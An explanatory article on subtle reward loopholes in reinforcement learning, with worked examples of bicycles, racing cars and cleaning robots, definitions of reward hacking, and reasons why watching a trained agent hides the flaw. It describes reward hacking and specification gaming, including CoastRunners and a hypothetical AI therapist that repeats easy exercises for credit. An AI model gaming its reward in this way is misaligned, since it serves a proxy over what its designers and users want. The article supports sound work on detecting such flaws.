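# Subtle reward loopholes: flaws that limit an agent's performance without producing absurd behaviour

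## Rewards, returns and two kinds of loophole

A subtle reward loophole is an error in a reward function that makes a trained agent perform worse than it could, although everything it does looks sensible. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. People usually design the reward, and some of their mistakes produce well-known absurdities, such as a racing boat that circles a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Other mistakes only make the agent somewhat worse at its job. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) described such errors in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a study of reward functions for self-driving cars, and remarked that observers have more trouble finding them.

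### How a reward function ranks behaviour

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives information about the environment's current state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The reward function assigns a number to that transition. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

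Klassen (2016) gives a small example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of four places, with a goal beyond the last one. The places are the states, and the actions are a step forward and a step back. Every step between two places has a reward of −1, and the step into the goal has a reward of 100 and ends the run. If the bicycle starts at the first place and follows the policy "always step forward", its trajectory has four steps, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 100.

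The sum of the rewards over a trajectory is its return, here 97. In symbols, a trajectory τ that passes through states s₁, s₂, … by actions a₁, a₂, … has the return

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … 

where R is the reward function. Chance usually plays a part, so the same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average of G(τ) over the trajectories that π produces, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the bicycle's final step fails one time in ten, and the run then ends with no payment. The policy "always step forward" now earns 97 in nine runs out of ten and −3 in the remaining one, so its expected return is 0.9 × 97 − 0.1 × 3, or 87.

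Any reward function, good or bad, ranks all possible trajectories by their returns and all possible policies by their expected returns. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Knox and colleagues describe many learning algorithms as a loop that estimates the expected return of the current policy from experience, then uses the estimate to choose a better policy. The algorithm has no information about what its designers want beyond these returns. The same is true in neighbouring fields, where control engineers minimise a cost and utility theorists maximise a utility.

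### The designed reward and the true objective

The true objective is what the designers or other stakeholders want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The designed reward is the function they train the agent on. The two differ partly because, as Booth, Knox and colleagues observe, a reward that matches the true task exactly is often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that almost never succeeds at first learns very little from such a reward, so experts commonly substitute a denser one that they find by trial and error. The denser reward may include reward shaping, which is extra reward given to guide learning.

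Another reason is that people's wishes are hard to put into a formula. Knox and colleagues consider a car that earns, at every time step, the fraction of the route it has just covered, so that a complete trip earns a total of 1. Under this reward, a car that always stops halfway has the same expected return, 0.5, as a car that completes half of its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would nonetheless choose a ride service that cancels half the time over one that always leaves them halfway to work.

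Every trajectory thus has two returns, one counted by the designed reward and one by the true objective, and the gap between the two rankings can cost something. To measure the cost, let J now stand for expected return counted by the true objective. Let B be the policy that is best by the true objective, and let D be the policy that is best by the designed reward. The performance lost to the flaw is

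J(B) − J(D).

Both terms use the true objective. The designed reward enters only by deciding which policy D is.

A variation on Klassen's bicycle illustrates the formula with numbers. Suppose the designers add a one-time bonus of 3 for passing a signpost that they believe is on the way to the goal, but the signpost is actually on a side path that adds two steps. The direct route returns 97 under both the true objective and the designed reward. The route past the signpost returns 95 under the true objective and 98 under the designed reward, so a perfectly trained agent always takes it, and the performance lost is 97 − 95 = 2. The agent still reaches the goal every time, and a spectator who did not know the map would see a bicycle riding steadily to its destination.

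Researchers also call this difference regret. Judging a reward by regret is stricter than some formal definitions of a bad reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a designed reward that is reasonably correlated with the true objective counts as hackable only if its best policy does worse, by the true objective, than some reference policy. If the reference policy for the bicycle is a dawdling rider who scores 90, the signpost agent's reward does not count as hackable, because the agent scores 95, even though that is 2 points short of the best policy. The definition therefore misses subtle loopholes, which lead to policies that score above the reference but below the best.

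A definition from 2022 errs in the other direction. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), it counts a designed reward as hackable if the reward ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true objective. The signpost reward easily meets that test. But the test does not measure the size of the disagreement, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that it does not establish whether the trained policy performs well or badly.

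### Blatant and subtle loopholes

In Klassen's own example, the designers of the bicycle problem add a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal but deduct nothing for a step away. The designed reward is then 2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, so a round trip earns 1. Riding straight to the goal returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. After 107 round trips, the bicycle has collected more than that without reaching the goal. Each round trip lowers the true return by 2, so the performance lost has no upper limit unless something else ends the run.

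Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of this sort, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and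 went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

These are blatant loopholes, meaning that exploiting them visibly takes over the agent's behaviour. Even without knowing the best possible lap time, an observer can tell that a burning boat in a lagoon is not racing.

Knox and colleagues draw the contrast with subtle loopholes in Section 4.4 of their paper, which deals with loopholes that agents learn to exploit. After citing catastrophic examples of the circling kind, they add that loopholes can also be subtle, "not dominating performance but nonetheless limiting it", and that these are harder to find by observing learned behaviour. Their example is a racing-game agent that Jaritz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a reward for staying near the centre of the track. Jaritz and colleagues wrote that their cars fell short of the optimal trajectories,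 partly because the car would always try to stay in the centre. A car that stays in the middle through every bend looks carefully driven, but it is slower than one that cuts across.

The statement is an observation made in one sentence of a long paper, which does not count subtle loopholes or measure how much they reduce performance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already noted that flaws of this family often go undetected when they occur inside a larger system. Blatant and subtle loopholes differ in degree. In the bicycle problem, a bonus of 3 leads the rider to shuttle endlessly if it can be collected repeatedly, and to take a slightly longer route if it can be collected only once.

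### What a subtle loophole resembles

Mediocre performance has other causes besides reward loopholes, so a designer who sees an agent score 95 where 97 was possible cannot tell from the score alone what went wrong.

The agent may simply not have finished learning. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that even an agent with a correct reward may fail to reach the best policy, because it explores too little, because the rewards are too sparse or because training stalls under badly chosen settings. Let T be the policy that training actually delivered. The whole shortfall then splits into two parts:

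J(B) − J(T) = [J(B) − J(D)] + [J(D) − J(T)].

The first bracket is the loss from the flawed reward, and the second is the loss from imperfect learning. More or better training can reduce the second but not the first. The second bracket can also be negative. For example, a half-trained bicycle agent that has not yet discovered the signpost takes the direct route and scores 97, and further training lowers its score to 95. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

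Researchers can separate the effects of the reward from those of the learning algorithm only if they report the return under the designed reward as well as other measures of performance, and they often do not. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards, and three reported this return. In most of the eight, readers cannot tell how much of the undesirable behaviour, such as frequent collisions, came from the reward and how much from the learning algorithm.

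The two causes can also mix. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, a method that shifts a policy by small steps towards outputs that earn more than its current average. The untrained policy may produce a poor output more often than the best one. If the designed reward scores that poor output above the current average but below the best output, the policy can drift towards the poor output and stall there. If the best output still has the highest designed reward, the first bracket is zero, yet an error in the reward holds the agent back. Longer training may eventually fix this, but it will never fix the problem with the signpost.

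A low score may also mean that the task is hard. Klassen's slides describe a grid world where an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so an agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step. An agent that needs twelve or thirteen steps to cover ten squares may be acting optimally. The definition of performance loss therefore uses the best policy available in the actual environment as its baseline, not a flawless run. In practice nobody knows J(B) for a task like city driving, so it is easy to mistake a loophole for difficulty.

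Knox and colleagues distinguish shaping bonuses, such as a reward for staying in the middle of the road, from deliberate trade-offs between things people want, such as fuel economy and safety. A reward for saving fuel discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision, which resembles the problem with the middle-of-the-road reward. But they argue that if the designers have weighted fuel and collisions correctly, optimisation may do worse on one to do better on the other without worsening the overall result by the true objective. With a shaping bonus, an agent can raise the bonus at the expense of that overall result.

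That argument holds only if the trade-off is weighted correctly. If the reward puts too much weight on fuel, the trade-off becomes a flaw, though the car's behaviour may look much the same. The right weights also depend on whose interests count, and passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators do not all want the car to drive the same way. So a designer cannot tell whether a cautious or thrifty habit is a loophole by studying the agent alone, because the answer also depends on someone's judgement of what the habit is worth.

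### The name "reward hacking"

Most of the literature discusses loopholes as "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Knox and colleagues object that these terms "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" when the agent has correctly optimised a flawed function. The circling boat found the behaviour that its designers' reward function ranked highest, without breaking any rule as a hacker would.

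Researchers who use the terms mostly agree about the cause. Amodei and colleagues write that, from the agent's point of view, an exploit is a valid strategy like any other. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. They attribute such behaviour to the misspecified task rather than to a fault in the learning algorithm, and add that it is a good sign for someone who is only testing algorithms. "Hacking" fits better when an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the code or the stored value. Leike and colleagues call this reward tampering, which is a different problem from a badly written reward function.

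The usual name has a further drawback for subtle loopholes, since it suggests that the agent will be visibly cheating. The car in the middle of the track is not, so a designer looking for a trick will probably overlook it.

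## How a small flaw in the reward lowers the best reachable performance

A racing car that keeps to the middle of the track is a convenient case to study because its true objective, a short lap time, is easy to state. The example below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### How an extra term moves the optimum

Suppose a car drives the whole lap at a distance of d metres from the centre of the track towards the racing line, the path that takes bends on the inside. Its lap time in seconds is

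T(d) = 60 − 8d + (8/3)d².

A lap in the centre takes 60 s. Moving out shortens the lap to a minimum of 54 s at d = 1.5, and moving out further lengthens it again. If the designed reward were the negative lap time, a perfectly trained agent would choose d = 1.5.

Now the designers, worried about cars leaving the road, also charge w for each metre of d, so the designed reward for a lap is −T(d) − wd. Take w = 2 and a car on the best line. Moving 10 cm back towards the centre adds less than 0.03 s to the lap, because the lap time barely changes near its minimum, and it saves 0.2 in charges. The agent therefore moves in. Each further centimetre costs more time than the one before, and the agent stops where the time lost per metre, 8 − (16/3)d, equals the charge w. Solving for d gives

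d = 3(8 − w)/16.

Putting this back into T(d) shows that the lap is 0.09375w² seconds longer than the best one.

| Charge w per metre | Distance d the agent chooses | Lap time | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 m | 54 s | 0 s |
| 2 | 1.125 m | 54.375 s | 0.375 s |
| 4 | 0.75 m | 55.5 s | 1.5 s |
| 8 | 0 m | 60 s | 6 s |

The time lost is J(B) − J(D) from the previous section. At w = 2 the car still moves three quarters of the way to the racing line and is 0.7 percent slower than it could be. A spectator would hardly notice the difference, but a designer can expose the flaw by comparing one of the car's laps with an edited version of that lap, as a later section explains.

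The loss grows with the square of w because doubling the penalty doubles both how far the agent moves from the best line and the average time lost per metre moved. The same holds near any smooth optimum. At a small distance x from the best choice, the true objective has fallen by about ½kx², where k measures how sharply it curves. An extra term with slope w moves the optimum by w/k, so the loss is ½k(w/k)², or w²/(2k). In the lap example, k is 16/3, so a penalty of 0.2 per metre would add less than four thousandths of a second to the lap time. Losses this small are why people often expect small reward errors to do little harm.

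Since k is in the denominator, the same extra term does more harm when the optimum is flatter. Where many ways of acting are almost equally good, even a weak term can shift the agent a long way. If the lap time rose only a quarter as steeply on either side of the best line, a penalty of 2 would pull the car all the way to the centre and add 1.5 s to the lap instead of 0.375 s.

### Choices with nothing in between

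The square law also requires a continuous range of options. Suppose a row of bollards leaves the car only two paths, the centre at 60 s and the racing line at 54 s. The charge raises the racing line's total to 54 + 1.5w. For any w below 4, the agent still takes the racing line and loses no time. Just above 4, it switches to the centre and loses the full 6 s, where a car free to choose any line would have lost about 1.5 s. The signpost bonus from the previous section works the same way. The side path adds two steps, so a bonus of 1 changes nothing, while a bonus of 3 or 50 lowers performance by 2 points.

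A simple limit covers both kinds of case. Let S(π) be the expected total of the extra term under policy π. Since D is the best policy by the designed reward, J(D) + S(D) is at least J(B) + S(B), and rearranging gives

J(B) − J(D) ≤ S(D) − S(B).

The loss can never exceed the extra reward that the agent gains by abandoning the best policy. In the signpost example, the gain is 3 and the loss is 2. For the car between the bollards, the gain is just over 6 and the loss is 6. To judge how bad a flaw could be, a designer can therefore work out how much extra reward an agent can accumulate over a whole run. The extra reward at a single step can be misleading, as with the bicycle that shuttles back and forth forever.

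### The racing agents

The real counterpart of the lap example comes from Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to drive in World Rally Championship 6, a realistic rally game, using only the camera image and the car's speed. A score at the end of the track was too sparse to learn from, so they computed a reward at every frame. An earlier design had used the speed v and the angle α between the car's heading and the road. In their tests, that reward did not stop cars from sliding along the guard rail, since the rail runs parallel to the road. They therefore subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

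R = v(cos α − d).

A car pointing straight along the road earns v(1 − d) per frame, where v is its speed and d is its distance from the centre. At d = 0.1, it has to drive 11 percent faster to earn as much as it would in the centre.

The trained agents drove fairly smoothly and even learned to drift with the handbrake, but they did not keep to the inside of turns. Jaritz and colleagues blamed this on both the network's lack of anticipation and the reward's pull towards the centre of the road, but did not measure how much each contributed.

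They did compare rewards, by retraining the same network on a single track. Without the distance term, the car averaged 106.3 km/h and hit objects 9.2 times per kilometre. With it, the car averaged 91.4 km/h and hit objects 2.3 times per kilometre. The 14 percent difference in speed does not measure the performance lost to the flaw, because neither car was driving the best possible race. Neither reward penalised collisions directly, so which car was better depends on how much collisions matter to whoever is judging.

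Another variant tested by Jaritz and colleagues penalised distance from the centre only once the car had left the road, so it would not have penalised the racing line. It performed the worst of the three rewards that used this distance. They suspected that a partly constant function suits gradient-based training less well because it gives the learner no direction to follow over part of its range. This result helps explain why designers keep terms like the centre penalty, even though they distort the reward more. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a survey and benchmark for small-scale racing cars, still includes a reward that penalises distance from the centre line, alongside one for progress along the track.

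### Faster learning, lower ceiling

The centre penalty is a case of reward shaping because it encourages a way of driving instead of measuring the result. Knox and colleagues confidently identified shaping in 13 of the 19 autonomous driving papers they reviewed, considered two more arguable and found none in the other four. Across the 13 papers, shaping rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and increasing the distance to other cars. One paper penalised having the turn signal on.

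Such habits usually accompany good driving, but exceptions are easy to find. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic vehicle. Of the eight papers using reward shaping that Knox and colleagues examined closely, two acknowledged the shaping, and only Jaritz and colleagues discussed its undesirable consequences.

Knox and colleagues suggest that shaping can speed up learning while, roughly speaking, lowering the upper bound on performance, and that the designer may notice only the faster learning. They suggest this effect may be worse than the well-known danger of catastrophic policies. In the lap example, suppose that after a day of training an agent without the centre penalty still swerves about and laps in 58 s, while an agent with w = 4 has already reached 55.5 s. A designer who ends the experiment there will conclude that the penalty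 works, and for a one-day project it does. After a month, however, the unshaped agent may be close to 54 s, while the shaped one will still be at 55.5 s.

### Shaping that leaves the ranking alone

Shaping does not have to lower the best performance an agent can reach. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that Klassen's slides present, describes a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is typically higher for states that seem closer to success. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so an agent that moves to a better state and then back loses the bonus it gained.

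To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory through the states s₁, s₂, … , sₙ:

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₁).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If G(τ) is the original return and G′(τ) the shaped one, then

G′(τ) = G(τ) + Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₁).

Two trajectories that start in the same state share the term Φ(s₁). If they also end in the same state, or if the designer gives every final state a potential of zero, shaping adds the same constant to both returns, so the difference between them stays the same. Expected returns shift by that constant too, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

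Many algorithms also discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The safe bonus is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total discounted bonus over T steps as the final potential multiplied by γᵀ, minus the starting potential. If the potential is bounded, the final term approaches zero as runs get longer.

Klassen's slides apply the method to the bicycle. The four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with the goal at 9. A forward step between places now earns −1 + 3 = 2, as it did under the faulty bonus, but a backward step earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as without shaping, and riding straight to the goal returns 106, the original 97 plus 9. Giving the signpost a potential of 3 and its neighbours none repairs that example too. The rider gains 3 on arrival and loses 3 on departure, so the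 side path is again worth 95.

Unsafe shaping does not cancel out in this way. The rally car loses reward at every frame for its distance from the centre and never gets it back. A potential-based version would subtract reward when the car moved out and add it back when the car moved in. Without discounting, these changes would sum to zero over a lap that began and ended in the centre, whichever line the car took in between.

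The guarantee has conditions. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that the best policy can change if runs may end in states with different potentials. For instance, a car that crashes near its destination would keep the reward for getting close. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this but removes some of the guidance. In a task where only the goal earns a reward, all runs that miss the goal then have the same return, so the agent gets no lasting indication of which came closer. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that current systems often revise their guidance during learning.

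Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse that, apart from positive linear rescaling of the reward, differences in potential are the only additions that preserve the best policy in every environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment, as a signpost bonus of 1 is on the map described earlier, but a designer who relies on this has to know the map. None of the eight papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely discussed a guarantee of this kind or explicitly separated its shaping from its true reward (see the section on corrections).

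### Terms that are missing or counted twice

A reward with no shaping can also limit the best performance an agent can reach. Amodei and colleagues observed that leaving something out of a reward function amounts to being indifferent to it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car rewarded for progress towards its destination, with no term for the passenger's experience. Such a car may accelerate and brake hard, because it loses no reward by doing so, and it will accept any amount of passenger discomfort for a small gain in progress.

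A reward can also lower performance by counting the same cost twice. Knox and colleagues imagine a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include damage to the car itself. Suppose a narrow street causes scrapes that cost 3 euros per trip on average, and a detour around it wastes time worth 5 euros. The car should take the street. If both penalties include the scrapes, the street appears to cost 6 euros, so the car takes the detour and loses 2 euros on every trip, though its choice looks prudent. The designer has to find the overlap and remove it from one penalty rather than drop that penalty altogether, because the collision penalty also covers harm to other people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

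*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposed the strict definition of a hackable reward mentioned in the previous section. A designed reward that does not meet it is unhackable, meaning that raising the designed return can never lower the true one. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

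Coarse weights can have the same effect. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the reward ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

Even an unhackable reward can have a subtle loophole, because the definition allows the reward to score two behaviours equally when one is truly better. Under the reward that omits the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom and then stops gets the highest possible designed return, 2. Its true return is also 2, when 3 was possible. The reward never favours worse behaviour, but it gives the robot no incentive to clean the kitchen.

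The definition is also very hard to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can involve chance, a designed reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant. For example, the robot could always clean the attic and bedroom, or it could take a gamble that cleans all three rooms five times in six and otherwise none. The gamble scores lower on the designed reward, at about 1.67 against 2, but higher on the true objective, at 2.5 against 2. So almost every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, including many that would barely lower performance in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative and leave open when a hackable reward might be approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation.

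Other results suggest that the effects of leaving things out of a reward are not always mild. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that optimising a reward that covers only some of what people value can drive the true return arbitrarily low, under assumptions that include diminishing returns from each good. In experiments, Pan and colleagues (2022) built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

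### When a slight error is severe

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed a three-state environment in which a slight error leads to the worst possible outcome. The common state earns 0, and an attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt leads to a stepping stone, which earns −1. From there, the agent can move to the goal, which earns a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or on the stepping stone. Since the process never ends, performance is measured by the average reward per step. The best policy is always to move, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 with M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

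The error is to confuse what a state is worth in itself with what it leads to. A state's value is the future reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent following the best policy can expect from there. The stepping stone has a high value but a negative reward. If the designed reward blends the true reward with the value, and the value has a weight of 3 percent, the numbers above give the stepping stone a reward of about 1.9 instead of −1, while the other two rewards hardly change. An agent that stays on the stepping stone forever now averages 1.9 by the designed reward, and one that keeps moving averages about 1. A perfectly trained agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get. At a weight of 2 percent, the agent would have kept moving and lost no true reward.

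Marklund and colleagues prove that the same collapse occurs for any fixed minimum weight, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. They explain the suddenness geometrically. The possible long-run shares of time in the three states form a triangle, and optimisation picks one of its corners. When the reward tilts slightly too far, the optimum jumps to another corner, as the car between the bollards jumps from one line to the other.

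The limit on the loss still holds here. An error of 2.9 is small beside a reward of 100, but it is three times what the best policy earns in an average step, and the agent can collect it at every step. Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make an environment this sensitive:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and are easy to visit often, but their own reward is well below average.

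Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too restrictive for real settings. Still, they find a similar pattern in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder that it needed to cross to reach a key.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist that treats obsessive compulsive disorder with exposure therapy, in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute at first and for longer periods later. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist can earn the reward for a cure only once, but it can earn credit for short periods of resistance repeatedly. The policy that earns the most reward might therefore be to repeat the one-minute exercise and never go further, though each session could pass for ordinary treatment.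 Marklund and colleagues assume that a responsible provider would eventually notice and fix this, but warn that another intermediate goal might then cause the same problem.

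## Why watching the trained agent does not show the flaw

Designers usually check a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), where a rollout is one run of the trained policy. Knox and colleagues found no documented procedure for judging a driving reward. In their experience, designers look at the trained policies, judge them and consider how the reward might have contributed to any undesirable behaviour.

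Watching the trained agent can reveal a boat circling a lagoon in flames, but it is much less likely to reveal that a car laps 1.5 s slower than it could.

### The better behaviour never appears

The performance lost to a flawed reward is the difference between the policy that reward favours and a better one, but training produces only the first. In the lap example from the previous section, a centre penalty of 4 per metre leads to laps of 55.5 s, and someone watching them could not tell that 54 s was possible.

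Successful training makes the flaw harder to notice. A half-trained car tries many lines more or less at random, and some of its laps may come close to the racing line. Those laps earn less designed reward than laps nearer the centre, so the agent gradually stops driving them. The observer then no longer sees the only laps that might have raised doubts about the reward.

People who know what good performance looks like can sometimes supply the missing comparison. A racing driver would notice a car that stays away from the inside of every bend, and Jaritz and colleagues did notice this in their own agents. But observers can judge an agent only against the best performance they know. If an agent already does a job better than any person, few observers will suspect that its reward is limiting its performance.

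### A weak learner looks the same

Even if the observer knows that 54 s is possible, the shortfall can come from imperfect learning, as the first section explained. A car that laps in 55.5 s may be staying closer to the centre because of the centre penalty, or it may be rewarded for lap time alone and not yet have learned to move out any further. It would drive the same line at the same speed in either case.

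Gleave and colleagues object to the rollout method in general because a weak learner can lead a designer to reject a correct reward. The obvious next step is to add a shaping bonus to help the learner, and that bonus can introduce a subtle loophole into the correct reward.

A theoretical result suggests that the problem is fundamental. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, which requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of behaviour. They proved that an algorithm that prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate solutions available, which fit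 the data but get the reward wrong.

Designers are in a better position than such an algorithm because they wrote the designed reward and can calculate what any trajectory earns under it. Watching the car makes no use of that knowledge. A later section uses it to distinguish a weak learner from a flawed reward.

### Learning curves that rise and level off

Designers also track an agent's progress in numbers, but a flawed reward often causes no fall in the true return, so these numbers may not reveal the flaw. The table gives the lap time and the designed return at several distances from the centre. The designed return is the negative lap time minus 4 for each metre from the centre.

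| Distance from centre | Lap time | Designed return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 60.0 s | −60.0 |
| 0.25 m | 58.2 s | −59.2 |
| 0.5 m | 56.7 s | −58.7 |
| 0.75 m | 55.5 s | −58.5 |
| 1.0 m | 54.7 s | −58.7 |
| 1.25 m | 54.2 s | −59.2 |
| 1.5 m | 54.0 s | −60.0 |

A car that starts in the centre and drifts outwards improves on both measures until it reaches 0.75 m, where the drift stops. Its lap times fall quickly, then more slowly, and settle at 55.5 s. The curve for a car with a correct reward has the same shape but settles at 54 s. Unless the designers already know the best possible time, they will read either curve as a successful run that has converged.

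The true return does fall if the agent passes through better behaviour before reaching the behaviour that maximises the designed reward. A car that began on the racing line would slow from 54 s to 55.5 s during training, just as the half-trained bicycle agent of the first section lost 2 points when it found the signpost. Whether the curve of true return shows the flaw therefore depends on how the agent behaves at the start.

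Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommend keeping the true reward and any shaping reward in separate functions and plotting both returns over training. If the shaped return rises while the true return drops, the agent is optimizing the shaping reward at the expense of the task. The plot takes little effort and is worth making, but it would not reveal the flaw in the table above, where both returns would rise together. Most projects cannot make the plot because, as Knox notes, they have only one reward function and it is already shaped.

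### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An agent can also behave perfectly in every test and still have a flawed reward. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent's reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wishes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

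Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that behaviour narrows down the reward function without determining it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Take an observer who knows every best action in every state. To construct a reward that fits these observations, the observer can choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s and then pick rewards that satisfy

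E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality when a is one of the best actions in s and strict inequality when it is not. Here E is the average over the states s′ that the action may lead to, and γ is the discount factor. Ψ(s) then plays the part of the best return available from s. The best actions achieve it and all others fall short, but the formula places no limit on how far short. A penalty of 0.01 for leaving the road and a penalty of a million can therefore produce the same flawless driver. The difference matters on the day when an obstacle forces a choice between leaving the road and braking hard.

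In practice, observers see only the agent's trajectories. A well-trained agent visits only some of the states it could reach, so observers do not see what it would do in the others. Skalse and colleagues show that these trajectories put almost no constraint on the reward in the unvisited states, except that it must not be high enough to draw the agent there.

A subtle loophole can easily go unnoticed if it affects the agent's behaviour only in situations the designers did not test. Suppose the designers of the bicycle problem test their signpost bonus of 3 on maps where the side path adds five steps. The detour loses the agent more reward than the bonus adds, so the agent rides straight to the goal on every test map. On a new map where the side path adds only two steps, the same agent, retrained with the same reward, takes the detour. The designers could have found the bonus by reading their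 own code, but the test rides could not have shown them that it would change the agent's route.

The ambiguity is greatest for optimal agents, which are the ones designers most want to produce. Some models of behaviour assume that an agent makes mistakes, but makes the ones that lose more reward less often. An observer can then use the frequency of each mistake to infer how much reward it loses. A perfect agent makes no mistakes, so its behaviour doesn't provide this information. Skalse and colleagues found that the trajectories of optimal policies were more ambiguous about the reward than almost every other source of information they compared.

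Varied tests help. The same paper proves that combining two sources of information with different blind spots always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. It adds that most sources have similar blind spots within one environment, so collecting data from several environments is more promising. But the results also show that behaviour can reveal at most the average reward of an action, not how that average divides among the action's possible outcomes, which matters when the agent moves to a new environment. If braking usually stops the car and occasionally makes it skid, no amount of driving on a dry road reveals how much of the average comes from the skids. On ice, where skids are common, the average may be completely different.

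That warning applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads, as a reward for avoiding collisions usually does. The proofs also assume a finite environment, unlimited data and an observer who knows how the agent chooses its actions. None of these assumptions holds for a person watching a few dozen runs, so the ambiguity will generally be larger in practice.

### How many laps it takes

Chance is a further obstacle. Suppose that lap times vary with a standard deviation σ of 5 s, because of traffic, weather or the agent's own randomness, and that a flaw costs δ = 1.5 s per lap on average. The designers want to compare the flawed agent with a better one. They will accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula for the number of laps in each group is

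n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 25/2.25 ≈ 175.

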